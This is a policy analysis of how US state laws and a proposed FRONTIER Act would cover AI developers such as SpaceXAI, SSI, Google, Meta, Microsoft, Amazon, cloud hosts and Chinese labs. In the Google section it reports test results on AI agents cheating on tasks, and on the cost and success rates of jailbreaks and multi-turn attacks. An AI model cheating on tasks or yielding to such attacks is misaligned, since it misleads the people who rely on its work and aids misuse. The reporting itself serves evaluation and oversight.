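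It was just as unclear how Anthropic could return to the market. A week after the order, both models were still offline, and Anthropic and the White House were reportedly drafting a framework for deciding when the government should intervene. Anthropic did return, and by September it was selling a successor, Fable 5.1.

The FRONTIER Act would tie such orders to a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a similar power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. The government could block a model after independent testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. He would add protections against political favouritism, which the June order lacked.

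### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI. PitchBook (2026) values the AI business at $250 billion and puts its revenue at $3.2 billion. This revenue is more than six times the states' threshold, so SpaceXAI would be a large developer in those states even without SpaceX's other income, if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

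On its own, xAI might not have earned the $5 billion over three years that the FRONTIER Act's top tier requires. It should meet that condition if group revenue counts, because the group includes SpaceX's launch and satellite internet businesses.

SpaceX also earns money from a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, this contract alone would meet the $5 billion condition in less than two months.

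The contract complicates the spending condition, though. A data centre that SpaceX builds for its own training should count towards the $10 billion, but one it rents to Anthropic probably shouldn't.

Counting the whole group's revenue is still sensible because satellite subscriptions can help pay for both a larger training run and an auditor, even though they don't indicate how dangerous a Grok model is.

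Anthropic has no parent company of this kind. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust can choose most of the directors. Anthropic's large cloud investors therefore probably don't control it, so their revenue would not count as Anthropic's.

### Labs with money but no sales

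Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, is the clearest current example of a well-funded lab without revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. PitchBook values it at $32 billion and lists its revenue as zero.

No public figure shows whether SSI has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. If it hasn't, neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act covers it. If it has, this is where it would stand:

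| Rule | SSI's position if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| State laws | Lower tier: incident reports, but no safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier, however much it spends |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Covered only if it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research |

None of these tests uses valuation, which is reasonable because a valuation is an estimate of future profits and can halve in a week without any change in the lab's models. A lab's spending is a better guide to what it can train. But private companies don't have to publish their spending, so a regulator applying Anthropic's test to SSI would first need the power to ask for its accounts.

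PitchBook also lists Databricks, a data-software company with $5.4 billion of revenue. If Databricks trained its first model above 10^26 FLOP, the state laws would require it to have a full safety framework, while SSI could train ten such models without needing a framework. There is some case for requiring more of Databricks, because it would have many more customers who might misuse its model. But for the risk that a lab loses control of its own system, SSI should face the stricter requirement in this example.

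A company with no product also gives outsiders fewer chances to find problems. Customers and independent testers can examine Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, but only SSI's staff and people it invites can examine its models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since at least October 2025, when he said it was using fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. In December 2026, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that he had used the same term for Amodei's latest plan, which would require outside testing and a wait before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

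The charge is plausible in principle, because compliance costs burden small firms most. Suppose an independent audit costs $5 million. Anthropic earned that much in about 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with $20 million in yearly revenue would spend a quarter of it on the audit.

But the state laws would not require the start-up to produce a safety framework or hire an auditor. A lab just above the $500 million threshold would pay 1% of its revenue for the same audit, which is unlikely to drive it out of business. Amodei supported these laws in part because they mainly required transparency. He argues that detailed rules written before the risks were clear could have imposed pointless costs and missed the real dangers.

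Compulsory testing before release poses a greater risk to competition. A month's delay could make a smaller lab miss its only chance to lead the market, and a regulator that relied on the biggest companies for expertise might copy their methods into the standard. Amodei now wants this kind of testing for models above a compute threshold, carried out by a government agency or by private organisations the government authorises.

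The June order created a similar risk without any legislation. After officials shut down Anthropic's models, they began writing a framework with Anthropic, and other labs may later have to meet it. Refusing to pass general rules therefore doesn't keep the leading companies out of the drafting, and it may give more influence to whichever company officials happen to be working with.

As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if no other lab does, but will adopt most other measures to slow development only if the whole industry does. A critic could see this as an attempt to slow down competitors, while a supporter could reply that a lab that slowed down alone would lose its place to a less careful one.

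The details of each proposal are better evidence than its proponents' motives. Two features of Anthropic's proposal count against the charge that the company wants to shut out small rivals. Its revenue and spending thresholds are high enough to exempt most start-ups, and its lower compute threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models. The proposal could still burden middle-sized competitors that are trying to catch up.

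Lobbying records would help settle the matter, because they could show whether OpenAI and Anthropic supported cheap testing for smaller developers and which amendments each company sought in private. If a leading lab had asked California to drop the audits from SB 53, the better complaint would be that it had weakened the rules for itself.

Evidence is also missing on what compliance costs and how smaller labs respond. If several stayed just below 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue and said audit costs were the reason, Sacks would have a much stronger case. Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028, should provide the first actual audit prices.

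## Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The four hyperscalers far exceed the revenue threshold in every frontier law. Amazon's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $201.9 billion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), which is more than 400 times the states' annual threshold of $500 million. Coverage therefore depends on whether each company has trained a model above the compute threshold. Google and Meta probably have. Microsoft's newest model is close to 10^26 FLOP, and Amazon's is probably well below that.

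### Spending on data centres and on models

The best-known figures for these companies' AI spending are their capital spending plans, mostly for data centres and chips. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives the plans for 2026. The last column below shows the figure closest to a research budget in each company's annual reports.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Nearest figure for research in its accounts |
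|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $88.5 billion on "technology and infrastructure", 2024 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Up to $205 billion | $49.3 billion on research and development, 2024 |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | $32.5 billion on research and development, year to June 2025 |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | $43.9 billion on research and development, 2024 |

Neither column shows what a company spends on developing AI models. Much of the new capacity will run models and other software for customers, and the FRONTIER Act's spending test doesn't count spending on that. The research figures include spending on phones, headsets, advertising systems and office software, and Amazon's figure also includes part of the cost of running its servers.

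A training run can cost a tiny fraction of these sums. Microsoft trained a new base model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia* ("Microsoft uses 16,000 Nvidia chips") (2026). At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the run's 14.6 million chip-hours would cost $58 million, about 1/2,900 of Microsoft's planned capital spending for the year.

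To be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a company must have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months, an average of $3.3 billion a year. That average is about 7% of Alphabet's research budget in 2024 and 10% of Microsoft's in its 2025 financial year. All four companies probably spend that much, but a regulator would need their internal accounts to prove it.

### Google

Google is at the frontier. It leads Arena's general ranking, although its Gemini 4 Argon trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in Artificial Analysis's October index. Google does not publish the training compute of its Gemini models, but at least one has very likely passed 10^26 FLOP. The company's expanded safety framework suggests that Google expects the laws to cover it.

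Google's models have performed poorly in some independent tests. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

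The gap between Google's two models matters for coverage, even though cheating on a task is much less serious than causing a catastrophe. A cheap model like Flash may well have taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, it isn't a frontier model, and the state laws don't require Google to produce a release report for it, however badly it behaves.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal method of getting past their safeguards for less than about $14,000. It did get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

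Cisco, the network equipment company, found a similar weakness in Gemini 3 Pro in May. Single harmful requests succeeded 18% of the time, but attacks spread over several messages succeeded 73%. Against Anthropic's models, these longer attacks succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Both tests used models that Google has since replaced, so Gemini 4 may do better. The tests still show that a rich company with a published framework can release a model with weak safeguards.

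### Meta

Meta's Muse Wonder is close behind Google's best model in Arena's general ranking. Meta has not said how much compute it used to train the model. In 2024 it disclosed using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an earlier open-weight model. A run about 2.6 times larger would reach 10^26. Meta has had two years and tens of billions of dollars' worth of new chips since then, so it has probably crossed that threshold.

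Anthropic's disclosure about its own compute is a reason for some caution, but Meta, like Google, has expanded its safety framework. A regulator should presume Meta is a covered developer and ask for its compute figures.

Meta also has an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, which is much less capable than the leading models. It solved 28% of the tasks in a software engineering test that Amazon (2026) ran on its own private data, compared with 81% for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon was promoting a competing model, but that can't explain all of such a large gap.

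There is less independent evidence about how Meta's best model behaves. FAR.AI's July leaderboard covered one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but none from Meta. Mandatory testing would be especially useful for a company like Meta, which has a highly rated model but few independent test results.

### Microsoft

Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models for years and is now building its own. On November 17 it released seven models, listed in Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). Microsoft says its coding model, MAI Code 2, reaches 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's coding performance at 5% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* notes that such comparisons rely on selected benchmarks, and that a coding model will be weaker at advanced mathematics or science. Microsoft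 is still working on a general-purpose frontier model.

Its first large reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was well below every threshold. Lockwood, in *MAI-1*, gives 35 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens for the first stage of training:

6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The larger MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token. Its compute can be estimated from the hardware. Each of its chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If Microsoft achieved 40% of that speed, the total is:

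16,000 × (38 × 86,400 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold and about half the American one. But the same chips are twice as fast in an 8-bit format, and the laws count operations regardless of precision. If Microsoft trained mostly in 8 bits at the same efficiency, it would have used about 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP and would already be a frontier developer.

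The estimate could also be too high. With 80 billion active parameters, 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 110 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Microsoft used for the earlier model. But Microsoft was still doing further training on MAI-Base-2 in October, which will add to the total. In California, a developer would be covered if it planned to pass 10^26 FLOP.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told employees that the company had trained a better base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, using a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. He was presumably talking about MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced the same day. If so, and if the 16-bit estimate is right, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the regime may not cover Microsoft's model even though it matches one that is covered.

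One of the November models, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, is built for security work. Microsoft reports that it beats GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task, and the company has limited access to a small group of customers. The FRONTIER Act applies only to foundation models, which must be "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Microsoft could argue that a security model meets neither condition, even if a later version took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The argument would be weaker if Microsoft had made the model by fine-tuning a general one.

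Microsoft has published a frontier safety policy, and in September 2026 it opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models (Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026)). Suleyman says preventing harmful actions by AI is his top priority and that the Hugging Face attack had drawn his attention to safeguards (The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026)). Most of the public evidence about the models still comes from Microsoft itself. For now, Microsoft should come just after Google and Meta in the order of coverage, though one more training run could move it up.

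### Amazon

Amazon released its best model, Ergo, on December 1. Earlier in the year it had stopped developing most of its Nova models and moved resources to a new research group under Pieter Abbeel, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*. Ergo is open-weight, and Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that it uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. To reach 10^26 FLOP in the first stage of training, Amazon would have needed:

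10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 3 × 10^14 tokens

That is 300 trillion tokens, ten times the amount used for MAI-Thinking-1. With 30 trillion tokens, training Ergo would have taken 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and a small amount of reinforcement learning would put it over. Amazon would need an enormous amount of later training to reach the American threshold.

Ergo is good at ordinary programming but well behind the frontier on harder work. These are some of Amazon's own results:

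| Test | Ergo | Best closed model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 20.5 | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive in charge of the work, also said that Ergo falls short of the latest closed models (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent*, 2026). The low scores on science and long tasks matter most here, because helping to make a weapon or running a long cyberattack would require both abilities.

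Amazon has a frontier safety policy. In Cisco's test, 7.9% of the longer attacks succeeded against Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's older models, which was the lowest rate of any model tested. That result is weak evidence of Ergo's safety, because anyone who downloads Ergo can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Amazon is the lowest priority of the four as a developer. A state or federal law would cover it only if another of its models, perhaps an unreleased one, had passed 10^26 FLOP. This could change soon, because Amazon plans to train larger models. For now, its cloud business is a better reason to regulate it than its models are.

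### How they differ from AI labs

Fixed fines deter a hyperscaler less than they deter most labs. Amazon's net income in the third quarter was $20.7 billion, or about $225 million a day. At that rate, it would earn California's maximum fine of $1 million in about six and a half minutes. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for breaking a suspension order would take less than 5% of its daily profit. Fines based on worldwide revenue, which the EU uses, still deter a company of this size.

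These companies can also quickly put a new model in front of a very large number of people. More than three billion people use Meta's apps every day. Exame reports that Microsoft has started putting its own models into Excel, Outlook and the programming tool GitHub Copilot. People who use Excel have not chosen a model and may not notice when Microsoft changes it. A model's mistakes can therefore affect more people, though spreadsheet work is not an obvious source of catastrophic harm.

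Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that every model is replaceable, and the company switches between suppliers to keep its services running. If that is true, suspending a model that millions of offices depend on would cause less disruption than a regulator might fear, and the regulator could ask each hyperscaler to show in advance that it can switch models.

Internal use of AI is harder to see at these companies than at a lab, because they have many more places to use it. Amazon's chip division has built a system in which AI agents use the same design and testing tools as its engineers. Ron Diamant, a vice president there, wants agents that can work for a week with little human intervention, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). Similar agents could work on cloud servers, warehouses or payments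 without customers knowing.

If Amazon has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it does not have to give the states a summary of the risks from internal use, even for agents that can access the servers of hundreds of thousands of businesses. A rule triggered by spending on AI research would probably cover Amazon, but the spending would be hard to prove.

### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Google owns part of Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in both. Mint reports that Microsoft's stake could be worth more than $100 billion. Amazon's two investments together could also be worth more than $100 billion, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. The frontier laws count affiliates' revenue, so it matters whether these stakes amount to control, a term that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws define.

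Other American laws define it in different ways:

| Area of law | What counts as control | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon or Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities regulation | Power to direct management and policies, through votes, contracts or otherwise | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bank Holding Company Act | 25% of any class of voting shares, power to choose most directors, or another controlling influence | Possibly | Probably not |
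| Merger notification rules | 50% of the votes, or a contractual right to choose half the directors | No | No |

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company, though new investment has probably reduced that share since. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove directors, so Microsoft had a large financial stake without the main legal means of running the company.

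Their contracts also suggest that Microsoft doesn't control OpenAI. Exame reports that an agreement in April 2026 made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. Microsoft keeps the licence until 2032 and remains OpenAI's main cloud partner. This gives it influence over OpenAI, and Suleyman's comparison suggests that it knows things about OpenAI's training that outsiders don't. But a large supplier can have influence and inside information without being able to decide what OpenAI trains or when it releases a model.

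The case that Amazon or Google controls Anthropic is weaker, since Anthropic's founders and a trust hold most of the formal power. But Anthropic depends heavily on its investors' data centres, and a threat to withhold capacity could influence its decisions. A court would probably want evidence of such pressure, or a contract that gave Amazon or Google a say in management, before treating either as a controller.

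The answer would change little for any of these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already exceed the revenue thresholds on their own. An affiliate's revenue and spending count towards a developer's tier, but its training runs do not make the parent a frontier developer. If a court found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, Microsoft would still have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act until it had trained a large enough model of its own.

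A broad test of control would matter more for smaller labs. If a hyperscaler bought 30% of a lab with $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years, the lab would gain a rich affiliate under a 25% test and move from the lowest tier to the highest, but it would stay in the lowest tier under a 50% test. Congress should choose one test in the statute, because investors will otherwise structure their stakes around whichever reading suits them.

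### A parent without an intermediary

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, may leave out a direct parent, even one with full ownership, because it counts only control "through an intermediary". American securities rules cover control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The bill seems to adapt this wording but omit "directly".

Suppose Amazon put its model research in a new subsidiary with $30 million in outside revenue, $2 billion in spending and a model above 10^26 FLOP:

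- If Amazon owned the subsidiary directly, there would be no intermediary. Read literally, the bill would ignore Amazon's revenue and put the subsidiary in the lowest tier.
- If Amazon owned it through a holding company, Amazon would be an affiliate. The group's revenue and AI spending would count, and the subsidiary would probably be in the top tier.

A simpler corporate structure would therefore mean lighter duties, which surely wasn't intended. The bill also counts companies under common control, which might help close this gap if Amazon owned other companies besides the subsidiary. But "through such intermediary" suggests that those companies must also be linked through an intermediary, and it isn't clear whether a shared parent counts as one.

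A court might read the missing words back in to avoid an absurd result, but a company facing fines of up to $1 million a day would have good reason to argue against that. The bill's section on rulemaking doesn't give the Under Secretary power to correct the definition, so Congress has to do it, and adding "directly or indirectly" would be enough.

The gap probably wouldn't affect Google, Meta or Microsoft today if they train models in their main operating companies, which have plenty of their own revenue. It would affect a group that moved its AI work into a separate company, whether to attract investors or to lower its tier.

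### Hosts

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. Amazon's service for this, Bedrock, had more than 300,000 active customers in October, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) ("AWS expands its alliance with OpenAI and presents the Ergo model"). Amazon has sold OpenAI's models through Bedrock since June. All three clouds have offered Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, since 2025.

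The frontier laws mostly don't cover model hosting. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which is what Bedrock does. But the resulting duties apply only to frontier developers, which excludes a host that hasn't trained any models.

This may be tolerable for an American model, since the regulator can deal directly with its developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. For a Chinese open-weight model, the host may be the only company in the country that a regulator can reach. In June, thezvi noted that Microsoft was considering a DeepSeek model for Copilot, its AI assistant. If Microsoft adopted it, a Chinese model could reach millions of American offices while its developer had no presence in the United States, and no frontier law would require anyone to assess it.

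A host could take on several duties:

| Duty | Why a host could do it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register the models it sells, with their developers and versions | It already keeps a catalogue | Renamed or modified copies |
| Check who uses the most dangerous models | It has accounts and payment details | Honest researchers may lose access |
| Report thefts of model weights and serious attacks | It runs the servers | It may not see what a model was doing |
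| Stop selling a model when ordered | It controls access | Downloaded copies keep working |
| Obtain a risk assessment of an open-weight model | Anyone can test the weights | Cost |
| Confirm how much compute a developer used | It sold the computing time | A developer may use several clouds |

Amazon's Bedrock already offers OpenAI's cybersecurity models only to eligible customers, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). A law could require hosts to run similar checks for an open-weight model with comparable abilities, whose developer cannot control who rents it.

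A weakness of all the thresholds is that regulators depend on developers to report their own compute totals. Cloud companies could help check these totals because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. They could tell a regulator that a customer had enough computing power for 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This would not work for Google, Meta or any other developer that trains in its own data centres.

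The host may also be the first to know about a theft. The FRONTIER Act treats unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, but only the developer has to report it. If someone stole Claude's weights from a cloud provider's servers, the 72 hours for reporting should start when the provider finds out, and the provider should have to tell both Anthropic and the government.

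### What hosts can know

A host can object that it doesn't know what its customers are doing, and customers often pay for that privacy. Business Standard reports that Amazon keeps no prompts or outputs from Ergo on Bedrock and gives its own staff no access to the system. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this. Requiring hosts to read and store everything would remove that protection and create a valuable target for thieves.

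A host can still detect some misuse without keeping the text. Software can check each request as it arrives, block the worst ones, and then delete the text. MarketBeat reports that Amazon is introducing a gateway that tracks model use by user, group and application. This tracking could reveal a new customer suddenly running thousands of agents. Such methods will miss careful attackers and sometimes stop legitimate security work, so the law should require reasonable precautions and not make the host responsible for every crime.

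A frontier law could deal with hosts' limited knowledge of the models they sell in much the same way as copyright law deals with websites. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that stores users' files can generally avoid paying damages if it removes infringing material after a proper notice. Under a similar frontier law, a government agency would test the leading open-weight models and notify hosts when one reached a dangerous level. Hosts would then have to restrict that model or stop selling it, but they would not have to guess which of the hundreds of models in their catalogues were dangerous.

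### The cost of host duties

Risk assessments would be the most expensive duty. If each cost $2 million and ten open-weight models needed one in a year, the total would be $20 million, or about $67 for each of Bedrock's customers. A small host with 500 customers would have to charge each of them $40,000. It would close or drop the models, and the big clouds that the rule was meant to restrain would gain customers.

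The waste is avoidable because every host sells the same weights. One assessment could cover all of them, and each could pay a fee in proportion to its sales. A host that substantially modified a model would have to test its own version.

Hosts shouldn't carry out these assessments without an independent tester, because they compete with the developers they would judge. Amazon promoted Ergo partly as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and DeSantis said customers were worried that new rules might block those models or make companies disclose their use, ABC Money reports. If Amazon had to decide whether Kimi K3.1 Pro was safe enough for Bedrock, rejecting the model would send customers to Ergo.

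### Self-hosting

Customers can avoid a host's checks by running an open-weight model themselves. Ergo needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte, and a single server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1.5 terabytes. A small company can rent such a server by the hour, often from the same cloud that sells the model as a service.

A rule for hosts that covered only ready-made services would therefore lead the most determined users to move from Bedrock to rented machines in an Amazon data centre. Amazon would see how much electricity they used and what they were billed, but usually not the model they were running. Extending the rule to rented machines would mean checking the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department similarly proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those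 training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Duties on hosting companies are better suited to detecting large operations than to catching one person looking for dangerous instructions. Running a thousand copies of a model for a week takes many servers, which someone has to rent or own. One person can use a single machine or a foreign host, and running one copy for an hour would still escape notice.

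The same limit applies to a ban on hosting Chinese models. It would stop the three big clouds from selling them to cautious businesses, which are unlikely to misuse them, while the files remained on public websites for everyone else. Registration would cost less, and a regulator would at least learn from it which models American companies depend on. If testing then showed that one of them could help make a weapon, an order to all registered hosts could cut off the easiest access to it within hours. The order should apply equally to Ergo or a Meta model with the same abilities, since a customer's location and intentions matter more for this risk than where the model was trained.

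## DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers

China has at least eight developers that a frontier regime might cover. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are conglomerates that fund AI from their other businesses, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are AI labs. The conglomerates easily exceed every revenue threshold, but some of the labs may not. However, the first threshold in the American laws is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and there is no good public evidence that any Chinese model has passed it.

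### Models and money

| Company | Recent model | Weights of main models | Revenue or funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Top model closed | $137 billion revenue, year to March 2025 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan 4 | Mixed | $92 billion revenue, 2024 |
| ByteDance | Doubao family | Mostly closed | About $155 billion revenue, 2024 (press estimate) |
| Baidu | Ernie family | Mixed | $18 billion revenue, 2024 |
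| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August 2026), V4.1 Flash (updated October) | Open | Sought at least $300 million, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (July 2026), then K3.1 Pro | Open | Sought $2 billion, June 2026 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | $1 billion annualised revenue, July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 2.7-trillion-parameter model planned in July 2026 | Mostly open | $53 million revenue, first nine months of 2025 |

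Some of the labs depend on the conglomerates for money. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, and its June fundraising would have valued it at about $30 billion, according to Chen (2026) in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. In April, DeepSeek was negotiating with the same two companies over its first outside funding, Investor.bg reports in *DeepSeek представя флагманския си AI модел една година след първоначалния пробив* ("DeepSeek presents its flagship AI model a year after its initial breakthrough"). DeepSeek aimed to raise $300 million, according to Qu in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*.

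Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong. Its market value was about $80 billion in the summer, and it had just finished a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese chips, according to Inc. Russia. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) ("Chinese models reduce distance to the US to lowest level ever") reports that both Z.ai and Moonshot were still losing money in July.

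Revenue is a poor guide to how many people use Chinese models. DeepSeek and Tencent offer their chatbots for free, and anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that a price war could keep the whole Chinese industry unprofitable until 2030. A Chinese lab could have a hundred million users and still fall below a $500 million revenue threshold.

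### How much compute they use

The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many Chinese models from 2025:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (speculative) |

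Only Qwen3-Max exceeds the EU's compute threshold, and its estimated training compute is less than a sixth of the threshold in California's law. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released the same year, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Both estimates are speculative.

The 2026 models are larger, but their developers have mostly not published the figures needed for a firm estimate. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens or chips it used to train Kimi K3, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("understanding Kimi K3's pretraining in one article"). Moonshot AI's information page for the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token.

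Its predecessor, Kimi K2, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (jianyuh (2025), in *Read on Kimi-K2*). If Moonshot used no more text for K3, the first stage of training took:

6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it excludes reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used heavily. *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* ("beyond a million tokens, Kimi K3 starts learning to 'pause'") (许, 2026) reports that Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes for training and testing K3. K3 has therefore very probably passed the threshold.

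It is much less likely to have reached 10^26. The table shows how many tokens the first stage of training would need to reach each threshold. The GLM-5.3 row assumes 40 billion active parameters, the number in Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 340 trillion |
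| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion (assumed) | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |

Even if Moonshot spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on the first stage of training, K3 would have needed 80 trillion training tokens to exceed 10^26 operations, five times as many as K2 used. Moonshot's likely hardware also suggests that K3 fell short of that threshold. 腾讯科技 supposes that the company has several thousand chips comparable to Nvidia's Hopper generation. 5,000 such chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations.

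No comparable estimate is possible for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max or for the best models from Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. These companies can afford many training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they would need to get the chips.

### How far behind they are

The most detailed government comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, a US agency that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that it was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly level with GPT-5.

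CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted these values to the results, then converted abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

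Other measures from 2026 give gaps ranging from three months to about eight, or don't convert the gap to time at all:

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate, April | V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
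| UK AI Security Institute, July | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| LiveBench, September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model | 81.1 and 83.4 points |
| Artificial Analysis, November | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 and 65 points |

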